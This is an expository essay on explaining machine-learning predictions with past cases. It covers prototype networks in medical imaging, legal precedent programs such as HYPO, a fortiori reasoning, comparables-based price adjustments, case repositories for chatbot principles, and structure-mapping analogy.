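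Of the 42 hip prototypes that counted towards a fracture, 20 responded only to a particular X-ray view, which emergency room staff take when a patient cannot move. The view is a good clue because immobile patients often have a broken hip, but the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows that the patient cannot move. When Nauta and colleagues disabled these prototypes by setting their weights to zero, the network gave a score of zero to about half of the images with that view, so it had evidently found no other evidence of a fracture in them.

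They could test another shortcut more directly. In a public collection of skin images, half of the pictures of benign lesions contain coloured calibration patches, while none of the pictures of malignant lesions do. Nauta and colleagues found 43 prototypes related to the patches. They then used malignant images with patches pasted in to see how much the network relied on them:

| Test images | Correct before removal | Correct after removal |
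|---|---|---|
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| All original images | 94.1% | 93.5% |

The original network had higher overall accuracy, but a coloured sticker could make it classify a cancer as harmless. Removing the prototypes almost eliminated this weakness without retraining. The network was still not a good detector of skin cancer, since it missed nearly a third of the malignant lesions.

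The prototypes also exposed mistakes in the data, such as a hand X-ray labelled normal despite showing metal, and ankle images with casts, which should not have been in the collection. Such checks require people to understand what a prototype represents. Elhadri and colleagues warn that people find it hard to judge prototypes that mix several concepts. They also report that medical prototype networks often miss the relevant region and learn many irrelevant prototypes.

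Geerdink (2025), who had worked on the fracture study, wrote that nobody had yet developed an interface for using PIP-Net in clinical work and that its practical effectiveness remained unexplored. His project aimed to build such an interface for hip fractures.

### Clinicians with and without examples

The clearest improvement comes from a study of electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity that intensive-care staff use to look for seizures and other potentially harmful patterns. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that compares each recording with prototypical ones. A prototype can belong to two classes at once because some recordings fall between two patterns.

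Eight people completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them an EEG expert. They sorted the same 100 recordings into six categories twice, two weeks apart. One group had the network's help the first time and the other the second time, so practice should not have favoured either condition. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and every participant did better with help.

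This is a large gain, even for such a small study, but it is impossible to tell how much the examples contributed. With help, participants saw a similar prototype next to a bar chart of the network's predictions, and they could have improved just by choosing the category with the tallest bar. Pairs of participants also agreed more often, 62% of the time instead of 47%, but this would also happen if they all followed the same bars. A third condition with only the bar chart would have separated the two effects. In the bird experiments that included such a condition, plain neighbours did not improve people's overall accuracy.

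The recordings were also easier to classify than those on a ward, because Barnett and colleagues chose ones on which experts largely agreed. They included equal numbers from each of the six categories, but in data from a second hospital, 60% of recordings were in the category "other", so staff there might find the network less helpful or trust it too readily.

Research on skin cancer comes closer to isolating the effect of the examples. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval*, used a network to find past images similar to a new one. Diagnoses based on the retrieved images were about as accurate as the network's predictions, and the researchers thought the images might help clinicians more than the predictions would.

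Two years later, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). They showed clinicians a network's output in different forms, including a probability for each possible diagnosis and a set of similar images. The probabilities helped more than the images. Because the study varied the form of the output, it gives better evidence about the effect of examples than the EEG study does. But it compared images with probabilities, so it doesn't show whether images would help someone who already had the probabilities.

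The result may have arisen because clinicians can read the network's conclusion directly from a probability, but have to work out a diagnosis themselves from similar images. That extra work might help them notice when the network is wrong. But the researchers also found that faulty output could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts.

### Rare diseases

Doctors may most want a precedent when a disease is rare, but a prototype network needs enough cases to learn from. The mammography researchers left out a fourth type of lesion edge, made up of many small lobes, because they had only 41 images of it. The network would still score such a lesion for each of the other three types, but it would have no prototype with a similar edge.

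Rare conditions also make a network hard to evaluate. In the ECG study, a handful of the 71 findings had only one positive case among the test recordings. The average AUROC gives each finding equal weight, so for each of these findings, one patient determines 1/71 of the average. If the network ranked that patient in the middle instead of at the top, the AUROC for that finding would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the average by 0.007, which is more than half of the gap between the prototype network and the best ordinary one.

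Searching for similar images has an advantage here, because someone can add a rare case to the collection without retraining the network. Tschandl and colleagues' earlier study took networks trained to recognise three diagnoses and tested them on a collection that contained eight. The score for ranking the correct diagnoses was about twice as high with retrieval as with the networks' own predictions (0.368 against 0.184 for one network, and 0.403 against 0.198 for another). Retrieval can return a picture of a disease that the network never learned to name, but whether the picture is a good comparison still depends on a measure of similarity learned from other diseases.

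### The patient on the screen

Bektaş and Gönen prefer prototypes that are real patients, because a doctor can then open the medical record. The record could show how the patient was treated and how that turned out, which is much of what makes a precedent useful. But the more of the record the doctor sees, the easier it may be to identify the patient, especially if the disease is rare.

A prototype network limits the number of patients whose images are shown. IAIA-BL has eleven prototypes, so it shows images from at most eleven patients, and a hospital could ask each of them for permission. A system that searches all past images might show any patient's image. The images can also contain identifying text. Nauta and colleagues found a prototype that responded to writing in the corner of some hip X-rays, and they suggest using prototypes to check that a collection is properly anonymised.

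If a patient later withdraws permission, deleting the picture is not enough in designs that project each prototype onto a training image, because the network would still compare new patients' scans with numbers computed from that person's scan. The developer would also have to replace the prototype and check that the network still worked.

Bektaş and Gönen also accept artificial prototypes, provided that details such as laboratory results are plausible. These could protect privacy, but a doctor can't look up what happened to an invented patient. They also recommend federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. If that model used real patients as prototypes, however, doctors at one hospital could still see scans of another hospital's patients.

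## Can a past case explain a decision when it differs from the new one?

Even the most similar past patient differs from the new one in some way, such as age or another illness. A doctor who opens the old record still has to judge whether the difference matters. Most of the systems described so far leave that judgement to the user.

Lawyers and property valuers routinely deal with differences between a past case and a new one. A lawyer argues that a difference is irrelevant, or that it makes her client's case stronger. A valuer puts a price on each difference between two houses. Researchers have adapted both practices to explain a model's output.

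### Arguing from precedent

In the 1980s, the computer scientists Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that argued trade-secret disputes under American law. The plaintiff in these disputes must show that it made reasonable efforts to keep valuable information secret, and that the defendant misused a confidence or got the information by dubious means. The defendant typically replies that the information was available from legitimate sources.

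Bench-Capon explains in *HYPO'S Legacy* why a program that reasons from past legal cases cannot simply compare their facts. In one line of cases, courts treated a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as similar to a car, because all of them were dangerous but did not look it. HYPO therefore compared cases on 13 legally relevant aspects, called dimensions, such as how strictly the plaintiff had guarded a trade secret. A later program, CATO, replaced most of these with factors, which are either present or absent and always favour the same side.

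HYPO knew only 33 cases, too few for statistics, and its designers wanted it to reason as lawyers do. It produced an argument in three parts:

1. *Citation.* One side cites a similar past case that its own side won.
2. *Response.* The other side distinguishes that case, which means pointing out differences that weaken the comparison. It also cites counterexamples, which are cases at least as similar that went the other way.
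3. *Rebuttal.* The first side distinguishes the counterexamples and argues that its own weaknesses are not fatal, for instance by citing a case that someone won despite the same weakness.

HYPO ranked one precedent as more similar to the new case than another only if it shared every dimension that the other shared with the new case, and at least one more, so a precedent with three shared dimensions did not automatically rank above one with two. Unlike the lender who had to weigh income against debt, HYPO's designers therefore did not have to decide how much weight to give a bribe relative to a disclosure.

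Prakken (2020), in *A Top-level Model of Case-based Argumentation for Explanation*, gives a small dispute that shows how such an argument goes. It has two precedents, one involving deception and one involving bribery:

| Factor | Favours | Deception precedent (plaintiff won) | Bribery precedent (defendant won) | New dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
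| Defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Product is not unique | Defendant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product can be reverse-engineered | Defendant | No | No | Yes |
| Plaintiff told outsiders the secret | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The plaintiff cites the deception precedent, in which an earlier plaintiff had also taken security measures and won despite telling outsiders the secret. The defendant replies that the new case differs because he deceived nobody and anyone could work out the secret by taking the product apart. He also cites the bribery precedent, where the plaintiff lost despite the bribe.

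The plaintiff can now downplay the differences. Bribery and deception are both questionable ways of getting a secret, so the bribe can take the place of the missing deception. A product that can be reverse-engineered and a product that is not unique both suggest the information was available elsewhere, so the deception precedent had much the same weakness. She can also distinguish the bribery precedent, because that plaintiff could not cite any security measures and sold a product that was not unique.

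A reader can learn from this exchange which differences matter and why, which a picture of the nearest case cannot show. But the argument works only if bribery can stand in for deception, and someone has to make that judgement. CATO's designers made such judgements by hand, grouping related factors under broader headings. Prakken leaves the groupings open, and his model even allows an arguer to reply, without giving a reason, that a difference does not matter.

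### When a precedent forces the outcome

Some differences need no argument because they only strengthen the case. If a court found for a plaintiff with weak evidence, it should also find for one with stronger evidence. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, and the philosopher John Horty gave it an exact definition. A precedent won by one side forces the new case to go to the same side if both of these conditions hold:

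winner's factors in the precedent ⊆ same side's factors in the new case

loser's factors in the new case ⊆ same side's factors in the precedent

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The winning side must still have all its advantages in the new case, and the losing side must have no new ones.

In the dispute about the bribed employee, neither precedent forces the outcome, because each fails both conditions. The plaintiff was not deceived this time, as in the deception precedent, and the product can now be reverse-engineered, which helps the defendant. Compared with the bribery precedent, the defendant can no longer claim that the product is not unique, and the plaintiff now has security measures.

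Suppose instead that the defendant had deceived the plaintiff as well as bribing the employee, and that nobody could reverse-engineer the product. The deception precedent would then force a decision for the plaintiff, because the new case would differ from it only in the bribe and the unique product, which both help the plaintiff.

The same rule works for quantities. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 30-year-old with five earlier offences who was classified as likely to reoffend. If youth and earlier offences both count towards a high risk, a 24-year-old with ten offences must be classified as high-risk too. The precedent doesn't determine the classification of a 45-year-old with seven offences, who is older but has offended more often.

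The rule also assumes that a factor favours the same side whatever else is true. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat a counterexample. Rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go.

### Training examples as decided cases

Prakken uses these ideas to explain classifiers. He treats every training example as a decided case, with its label as the verdict. To explain the classifier's answer about a new input, his method cites the most similar training example with the same label, then works through the objections and replies. The explanation shows whether the precedents force the answer and, if they do not, which differences one would have to dismiss to accept it. The Dutch national police have used the a fortiori rule in a system that helps staff classify web shops.

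The method doesn't examine the classifier's internal workings, so it offers what Gates and Leake call justification rather than transparency. Prakken accepts that the precedents and the classifier will sometimes conflict, and that either may be wrong. Such a conflict can still be useful. For example, an applicant refused by a bank's model has a strong complaint if the bank once approved a borrower with a lower income and larger debts, however the model reached its decision.

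This use of precedents depends on their not contradicting one another. Van Woerkom and colleagues measured how often they do. They call a case consistent if no other case forces the opposite outcome, and they call it a landmark if no other case forces its own outcome. Every case that is not a landmark is superfluous as a precedent, because a landmark already forces whatever it would force. These are four of their results:

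| Data | Cases | Consistent | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 100% | 23 |
| Customers of a telephone company | 7,010 | 95.6% | 6,009 |
| University admissions | 500 | 91.2% | 90 |
| Reoffending | 5,873 | 8.1% | 88 |

The first three collections are largely artificial. The last covers real people assessed with the COMPAS risk score and records whether they committed another offence within two years. Nearly all of its cases conflict with another case.

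Two people cause much of the conflict. One is a 23-year-old man with eleven earlier offences and 70 days in jail who did not reoffend. Treated as a precedent, he forces the answer "will not reoffend" for 4,036 people who look less likely to reoffend than he did. The other is a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend, and she forces the opposite answer for almost 5,000 people. There are only 5,873 people altogether, so more than 3,000 of them must get both answers from these two precedents alone.

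The conflicts probably arise because the outcomes in these cases were events rather than decisions. A judge who finds for a plaintiff rules that the facts were sufficient, which gives later courts a reason to treat stronger facts the same way. The woman's new offence was an unlikely event, and it gives no reason to expect that everyone with a worse record will reoffend. Another of the researchers' tests supports this explanation. When they simplified the data and replaced the real outcomes with the answers from a short list of rules about age and earlier offences, the conflicts disappeared. Precedents may therefore explain a model trained on a bank's past approvals better than one trained on which borrowers defaulted, though loan officers can contradict one another too.

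A high consistency score can also be misleading. The telephone customers' records hardly ever conflict because the precedents seldom apply. Of the 7,010 records, 6,009 are landmarks, meaning that no precedent forces their outcome. The score also depends on how the researchers decide which outcome each factor favours. When they used simple correlations instead of a model that considers all the factors together, consistency among the telephone customers fell from 95.6% to 59.2%, and the number of landmarks fell to 1,259.

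Courts also contradict one another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a plaintiff who took security measures and won, although the product could be reverse-engineered and the secret had reached outsiders. A second plaintiff lost despite a stronger case, with the same security measures, a deceitful defendant and no disclosure to outsiders. If a third dispute involves only security measures and a product that can be reverse-engineered, the first precedent forces a win for the plaintiff and the second forces a win for the defendant.

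The paper proposes settling such conflicts by considering when each court ruled and how senior it was. A bank could similarly prefer its recent decisions or those of its senior loan officers, but people who reoffended have no such ranking.

### Adjusting the old case

A fortiori reasoning can show that a house is worth at least as much as a smaller and shabbier one next door, but not how much more. To estimate the price, valuers look for similar houses with known prices, called comparables, and adjust each price for the differences between the houses. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of adjustment to explain a machine-learning model's predictions.

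The simplest way to adjust a price is to add or subtract a fixed amount for every square foot, but an extra hundred square feet may matter more in a small house than in a large one. Zhang and colleagues therefore move from the old house to the new one through a series of imaginary houses. Ideally, each step changes a single attribute, and the model's own predictions determine how much the step is worth. One of their examples starts from a house with a price of $600,000 (the totals differ slightly because of rounding):

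| Step | Change in price | Price after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Improve the condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Move from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from downtown | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

A second comparable has a price of $710,000, which comes to $662,300 after adjustment. The system then averages the two results, giving more weight to the more similar house:

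0.46 × $570,700 + 0.54 × $662,300 ≈ $620,200

Because the steps are separate, a reader can object to one of them. Here, moving a house about 80 metres closer to downtown adds almost $45,000, an adjustment that many valuers would question and that a single similarity score would have hidden.

Training finds the steps by balancing accuracy against simplicity, since simpler paths tend to follow the model less closely. It penalises any gap between the values along the path and the model's predictions. It also favours paths on which few attributes change at once, no attribute changes twice, nothing reverses direction, and the steps have similar effects on the price.

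The paths in this example do not follow the model closely. If a path followed the model exactly, its steps would add up to the difference between the model's predictions for the two houses. The model predicts $554,400 for the first comparable and $504,600 for the new house, a fall of $49,800, but the steps add up to a fall of only $29,300. For the second comparable, the model's predictions fall by $125,400, but the steps add up to a fall of only $47,700. This example may be unusually bad, since the step-by-step method followed the model more closely than the alternatives did in the researchers' tests. Even an exact path would only describe how the model's predictions change between two houses, because the model does not look up the comparables when it makes a prediction.

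Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 330 people recruited online, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each person saw comparables either alone or with one of three additions: a linear formula fitted to them, fixed-rate adjustments, or step-by-step adjustments. The number of comparables varied from one to four. After four practice cases with feedback, participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value, and the researchers used its midpoint as the participant's estimate.

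People shown step-by-step adjustments made significantly more accurate estimates than the others (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). They also did better on a measure that rewards a narrow range only if the true value is near the middle of it. The other three groups performed about equally well, so fixed-rate adjustments had no clear benefit over comparables alone. People made smaller errors with two comparables than with one, but errors rose again when they saw four instead of three. Ratings of helpfulness and ease of use did not differ significantly between the displays.

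It is less clear that the steps helped people understand anything. Every display included a calculated estimate, and in separate tests without participants, the step-by-step estimates were closer to the true values than the others. People could therefore have done better by staying close to the estimate they were shown. In an earlier study with 25 students, one participant who saw fixed-rate adjustments checked only that they went in a sensible direction and then followed the calculated price. Another was convinced after a few practice cases and felt too lazy to keep looking at the steps. As with the bar charts in the EEG study, a group that saw only the final estimate would have helped to separate the effect of seeing the steps from the effect of having a more accurate estimate. The task was also to estimate true values, so the results do not show whether people could tell when the model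 was wrong.

Five property professionals the researchers interviewed liked seeing one change at a time, because it matched their own practice. One objected that the imaginary houses have no market price, so each further step adds uncertainty. Another took a very large adjustment as a sign that the comparable was poorly chosen. The method cannot correct a poor choice, because it takes the comparables as given. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing comparables is difficult, and one professional wished AI could help find more.

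### Judged cases beside written principles

Developers often guide an AI system's behaviour with written principles, such as that a chatbot should be helpful and avoid harm. It can be hard to know what these principles require in a particular conversation, especially when people disagree about values. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose supplementing the principles with judged cases that a system could use as precedents. Each case pairs a question someone might ask with a judgement about which kinds of reply would be appropriate.

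The researchers tried their process on legal advice. They began with 33 questions, many from an online forum, and discussed them with 20 legal experts in six workshops. The experts considered five kinds of reply: a warning about the content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites facts, and a follow-up question. They said which replies they would accept and what their judgment depended on.

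In one case, the owner of a mobile game company asks what legal strategy to adopt. The experts thought that the right reply depended on, among other things, whether children played the games and whether the advertisers collected data. These considerations play the same role as HYPO's dimensions. The language model GPT-4 then wrote variations on the question in which the advertisers collected no data, collected it for themselves, or shared it with the company.

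In the last stage of the design, members of the public rate each of the five replies from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit the cases to remove any nonsense the language model has added. Feng and colleagues were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough judgements and corrections.

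A community could build its own repository and use it with different AI models, because the judgements are not trained into any one model. But raters may disagree, and two communities may judge the same reply differently. A system that used both sets of judgements would have conflicting precedents and no equivalent of a higher court to settle them.

Someone must still decide which past case is relevant. Suppose a person asks about a fitness app that sends users' heart rates to advertisers. The nearest precedent might be the game company or a question about medical records, and the two might call for different replies. The experts' dimensions help, but they came from discussions of particular questions, and a new question may depend on something nobody mentioned. If the system chooses by distance in a latent space, people may not recognise the similarity it finds. If it chooses by a written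 principle, that principle may determine most of the answer before the system consults any precedent.

Feng and colleagues trace their approach to casuistry, the practice of reasoning from particular cases that theologians and lawyers developed between the 14th and 17th centuries. Later scholars rejected it partly because it was easy to manipulate. People who are free to choose the precedent can often reach the conclusion they want. In court, the other side can reply with a counterexample. A chatbot that finds its own precedents has no opponent to do this, but its designers could make it search for the most similar case with the opposite judgement and explain why that case does not apply.

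## What does an analogy explain that a similar example does not?

Courts compared a coffee urn with a car because each held a hidden danger. A search for similar objects would miss that likeness. An analogy like this rests on the relations among the things involved, even if the things themselves are very different.

A financial consultant might also use an analogy. Suppose a bakery wants to borrow money for a special oven so that it can supply a supermarket. The most similar past case might be another bakery of the same size, which would show how a business like this one turned out. But the consultant remembers an airline that borrowed to buy planes for a single large customer, lost the customer and defaulted. The airline's case shows how this particular loan could go wrong, because the bakery could also default if it lost the supermarket's business.

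### Matching relations

The best-known theory of how people understand analogies comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) illustrates it with Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system. The sun attracts a planet and is more massive than it, and the planet revolves around the sun. The nucleus and the electron stand in the same relations to each other, even though the nucleus is not yellow or hot like the sun.

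Gentner distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the sun attracts the planet"). Higher-order relations connect whole statements, as when one fact causes another. In her theory, people interpreting an analogy ignore attributes and try to carry relations over from the familiar situation to the new one. They also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she calls the systematicity principle.

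This principle explains why people carry over "more massive than" but not "hotter than", although both statements compare the sun with a planet. Mass, attraction, distance and motion depend on one another, and temperature is not part of this system. If the planet were more massive than the sun, for example, the sun would revolve around it.

The number of features two things share doesn't determine how good an analogy between them is, as Gentner shows with a simple example. The analogy "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", because all that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first. It makes no difference that 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

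An analogy and a similar example differ in degree. Another star with planets would resemble the solar system in both attributes and relations, while an analogy shares relations but few attributes. *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* (Gentner and Markman, 1997) argues that people make both kinds of comparison by the same process. With a similar example, however, the viewer has to guess which resemblances matter, as with the two red, round objects. An analogy has fewer shared attributes that could mislead the viewer, but the viewer may need help to see the shared relations.

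### How the Structure-Mapping Engine works

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a computer program. It receives descriptions of two situations and looks for the best way to match them. For the atom, the descriptions contain these facts:

| Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|
| The sun's mass is greater than the planet's | The nucleus's mass is greater than the electron's |
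| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| Gravity causes the attraction | Opposite charges cause the attraction |
| The attraction and the difference in mass cause the planet to revolve | |
| The sun's temperature is greater than the planet's | |

The program then works in four steps.

1. *Local matches.* It pairs statements that use the same relation, such as "attracts" with "attracts". Quantities can match other quantities, so the sun's greater mass and its greater temperature can both match the nucleus's greater mass. The program pairs two objects only if they have corresponding places in matched statements.
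2. *Consistent combinations.* It combines these matches into the largest possible sets in which no object has two partners and the parts of matched statements also match. In the solar system, a single "cause" connects mass, attraction and revolving, so the program puts their matches together. Temperature has no such connection and ends up in a different set.
3. *Inferences.* It looks for statements about the solar system that are connected to a set but have no counterpart in the atom, and rewrites them with the atom's objects. The main set produces a new statement, that the attraction and the difference in mass cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus.
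4. *Score.* Each match receives some evidence and passes 80% of its total to the matches beneath it. Suppose three matches, one above another, each start with 0.5. The first passes down 0.4, which raises the second to 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. The second passes down 0.56, which raises the third to 0.78. Matches deep in a connected system therefore count for more. A set's score is the sum of its matches.

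The program found three interpretations of the atom. The one based on mass scored 6.03. Another paired the same objects but matched the sun's higher temperature with the nucleus's greater mass, and scored 4.04. The third matched the sun's mass with the electron's, and scored 1.87.

The best interpretation also supplied a cause that was missing from the description of the atom. A nearest-neighbour program copies the label of a similar case, whereas this program can copy part of an explanation. The explanation may still be wrong. The program has no built-in knowledge of physics, and Falkenhainer and colleagues describe its inferences as surmises that someone or something else has to test.

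### Who writes the descriptions?

In 1992, David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that the program receives descriptions that people have already limited to the relevant facts. The table above omits moons, comets and the colours of the planets. Whoever wrote it knew which facts the analogy needed, and the critics thought that finding those facts was the hard part.

Small choices of wording also matter. Falkenhainer and colleagues acknowledge that their program treats "the block is red" and "the block's colour is red" differently, although the two are logically equivalent. Another of their examples compares heat flowing from coffee to an ice cube with water flowing from a beaker to a vial. The program can match heat with water because the description lists heat as an object, like the coffee and the ice cube. The description thus affects the result much as the weight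 on income did for the lender.

Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell had built a program called Copycat that constructs its descriptions while it looks for a match. It solves letter puzzles. If abc changes to abd, how should iijjkk change? Replacing only the last letter with the next one in the alphabet gives iijjkl. But someone who compares the two strings may start to see iijjkk as three pairs, and then iijjll looks better. Copycat runs many small routines, chosen partly at random, that propose groups of letters and correspondences between the strings. Promising proposals influence what the program looks for next. If the string to change is xyz, the last letter has no next letter. Copycat can reinterpret xyz as a mirror image of abc, starting from the end of the alphabet, and replace x with the letter before it to get wyz.

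Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues replied in 1998. They accepted that people revise their descriptions as they compare things, but argued that two programs could take turns, one building descriptions and the other matching them. They also pointed out that Copycat's designers had supplied its concepts, which applied only to strings of letters.

PHINEAS, a program described in the 1989 paper, already alternated in this way. It first used the matching engine to compare how two situations changed over time, such as water levelling out between two containers and a hot horseshoe cooling in water. It then retrieved its theory of water flow and used the engine again to construct a theory of heat flow. The engine had handled more than 40 examples by then. Its designers used fixed rules and a standard vocabulary to avoid tailoring it to each one, and other programs generated some of the descriptions.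 In one comparison of water and heat, the program-generated descriptions led to fewer spurious interpretations than many handwritten ones.

This answers the objection that the engine works only on descriptions trimmed to fit. But people still chose the vocabulary. In one experiment, the designers let any relation match any other in the water and heat example, and the engine found 26 interpretations, with four tied for first place. Two of the four matched temperature with the diameter of the containers instead of the water pressure. So the engine had depended on a person using the same word for the same relation in both descriptions.

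The dispute was mainly about where descriptions come from. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports general agreement that once people have described two situations, they match them by aligning similar relations and pairing objects by their roles. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) add that one-to-one matching and the preference for connected systems appear in a wide range of mental tasks.

### People remember by appearance and judge by relations

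The engine is also given both situations, whereas the consultant had to think of the airline herself. Falkenhainer and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates how difficult this is. People read a large set of stories, then in a second session read new stories and tried to recall similar ones from the first.

In one of the old stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla offers him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In one new story, a country's neighbour attacks it with badly aimed missiles. The country offers to sell the neighbour its computers, and the neighbour promises not to attack again. In another new story, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who shoots her anyway.

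People were more likely to recall an old story when the new one resembled it on the surface, as the eagle story does. But they rated the analogies as sounder comparisons.

The engine reproduced this pattern. When it could match only attributes and simple relations, the eagle story scored higher than the country story, 7.7 to 6.4. When it looked for systems of relations, the country story scored higher, 22.4 to 16.8. Its rankings agreed with people's results in all five sets of stories the researchers tried. Falkenhainer and colleagues caution that the first comparison doesn't really simulate memory, because the engine did not have to find the old story among many others.

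If people behave this way with loans, the consultant is more likely to remember the other bakery than the airline, even if she would find the airline more instructive. A program that searched past loans by relations could suggest cases she would not have thought of. One that searched by size and industry would also tend to miss cases like the airline.

### When two differences match

A simpler form of analogy needs no description of causes. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) proposes explaining predictions by analogical proportions, statements of the form "a is to b as c is to d". If a bank preferred applicant a to applicant b, and applicant c differs from applicant d in the same way as a differs from b, this is a reason to prefer c to d.

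To measure how well a proportion holds, one first scales every feature to run from 0 to 1. One common formula then gives each feature this score:

v = 1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)| if both differences have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

The overall score is the average over all features. For yes-or-no features, a proportion holds if neither pair changes or both change in the same direction, which is true of 6 of the 16 possible combinations of values.

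Suppose the bank has already ranked a above b, and its model now ranks c above d:

| Applicant | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For income, a is 0.1 above b and c is 0.2 above d, so the score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. For debt, both differences are −0.2, so the score is 1. The average is 0.95. The bank can therefore explain that it preferred a to b, who earned a little less and owed more, and that c compares with d in much the same way. The earlier applicants, a and b, are not similar to c or d, who earn much less.

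Fahandar and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Learning to Rank Based on Analogical Reasoning*, had already used such proportions to make predictions. Their method finds the known pairs that form the best proportions with a new pair and uses a vote among them to decide which member of the new pair should rank higher. They found it highly competitive on data about sports, education, tourism and other subjects, and thought it especially promising for comparing objects from different subdomains. The selected pairs explain this method's rankings because the method used them to produce those rankings. For a model that ranks applicants in some other way, such pairs would show only that its answer fits past preferences.

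Proportions can also explain a classification. If the bank approved a and c but refused b, the proportion suggests refusing d. This is riskier because, as Dodge points out, a difference matters more near a threshold. Hüllermeier thinks analogies suit rankings better, since a preference is already a relation between two things.

The formula has weaknesses too. Suppose the bank adds years in the current job as a feature, and a is ahead of b by 0.01 while d is ahead of c by 0.01. These trivial differences have opposite signs, so the feature scores 0 and the average falls from 0.95 to 0.63. The result also depends on what "differs in the same way" means. Gentner's "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" holds for ratios but not for differences. By ratio, the two pairs of applicants are much less alike, since c earns twice as much as d while a earns only an eighth more than b. A loan officer who sees only the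 score of 0.95 can't tell that the pairs differ in this way.

### Everyday analogies and skin cancer

Analogies could also help people who lack the knowledge to understand an explanation. He, Balayn and colleagues tested this in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (2024) with 280 people recruited online, most of whom knew nothing about skin cancer. Each person judged whether 14 skin lesions were malignant or benign. For each lesion, they answered alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right for 10 of the 14 lesions.

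The first of five groups saw only the advice. The second also saw the medical signs the system had used, such as a type of streak, with a note on whether the evidence was strong or moderate. The third read sentences about the signs, for example that a certain type of streak was "definitely a sign of malignant". The fourth read the same sentences with an analogy added, for example that a beak is a definite sign of a bird. The fifth could press a button to see the analogy.

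The table gives average percentages. The third column covers lesions that people first judged wrongly, and the fourth covers those they first judged correctly.

| Shown with the advice | Final answers correct | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 | 53 | 32 |
| Signs | 64 | 49 | 48 |
| Signs in sentences | 65 | 70 | 35 |
| Sentences and analogies | 62 | 54 | 39 |
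| Sentences, analogies on request | 63 | 58 | 43 |

The third and fourth groups differed only in the analogies, so comparing them gives the clearest test. People who read the analogies were significantly less likely to accept correct advice. They seemed slightly better at resisting wrong advice, but the differences between the groups on that measure and in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The analogies also did not help people learn which signs went with which diagnosis.

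Only 24.5% of the fourth group found the analogies helpful, compared with 51.6% of those who could ask for them. People most often complained that they could not connect the analogy with the medical explanation. One participant wrote, "It was essentially saying water is wet". He et al. suspect that implausible analogies made people trust the system less, but how helpful people found the analogies did not correlate significantly with how much they relied on the advice.

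The analogies also relied on very few shared relations. The beak and the streak share only one, being a definite sign of something, and nothing connects it to a cause. Someone who understands the comparison still does not know why streaks suggest cancer, so unlike the solar system analogy, it has no explanation to carry over.

The researchers also did not choose the analogies mainly for how well they matched. Online workers had written them for other tasks, such as recognising rooms and high-calorie food. The researchers kept those that were grammatical, true and simple, picked 37 by hand, and had a program choose among these at random, according to the strength of the evidence. Five experts had rated a sample of the original analogies for how well the parts and relations corresponded, and had hardly agreed with one another. The study is therefore good evidence against adding stock comparisons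 to an explanation, but it provides little evidence about analogies in which the two things compared share a system of causes.

### Checking an analogy

Any analogy can mislead, so an explanation that uses one needs enough detail for people to find its faults. In the consultant's comparison, they need to know that the planes correspond to the oven and that the lost customer corresponds to the supermarket. If she mentioned only the airline, someone might think she was worried about the price of fuel.

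She should also state her inference that the bakery could not repay the loan if the supermarket stopped buying from it. The bakery's owner can then dispute this directly, perhaps by showing that other shops have asked for the bread.

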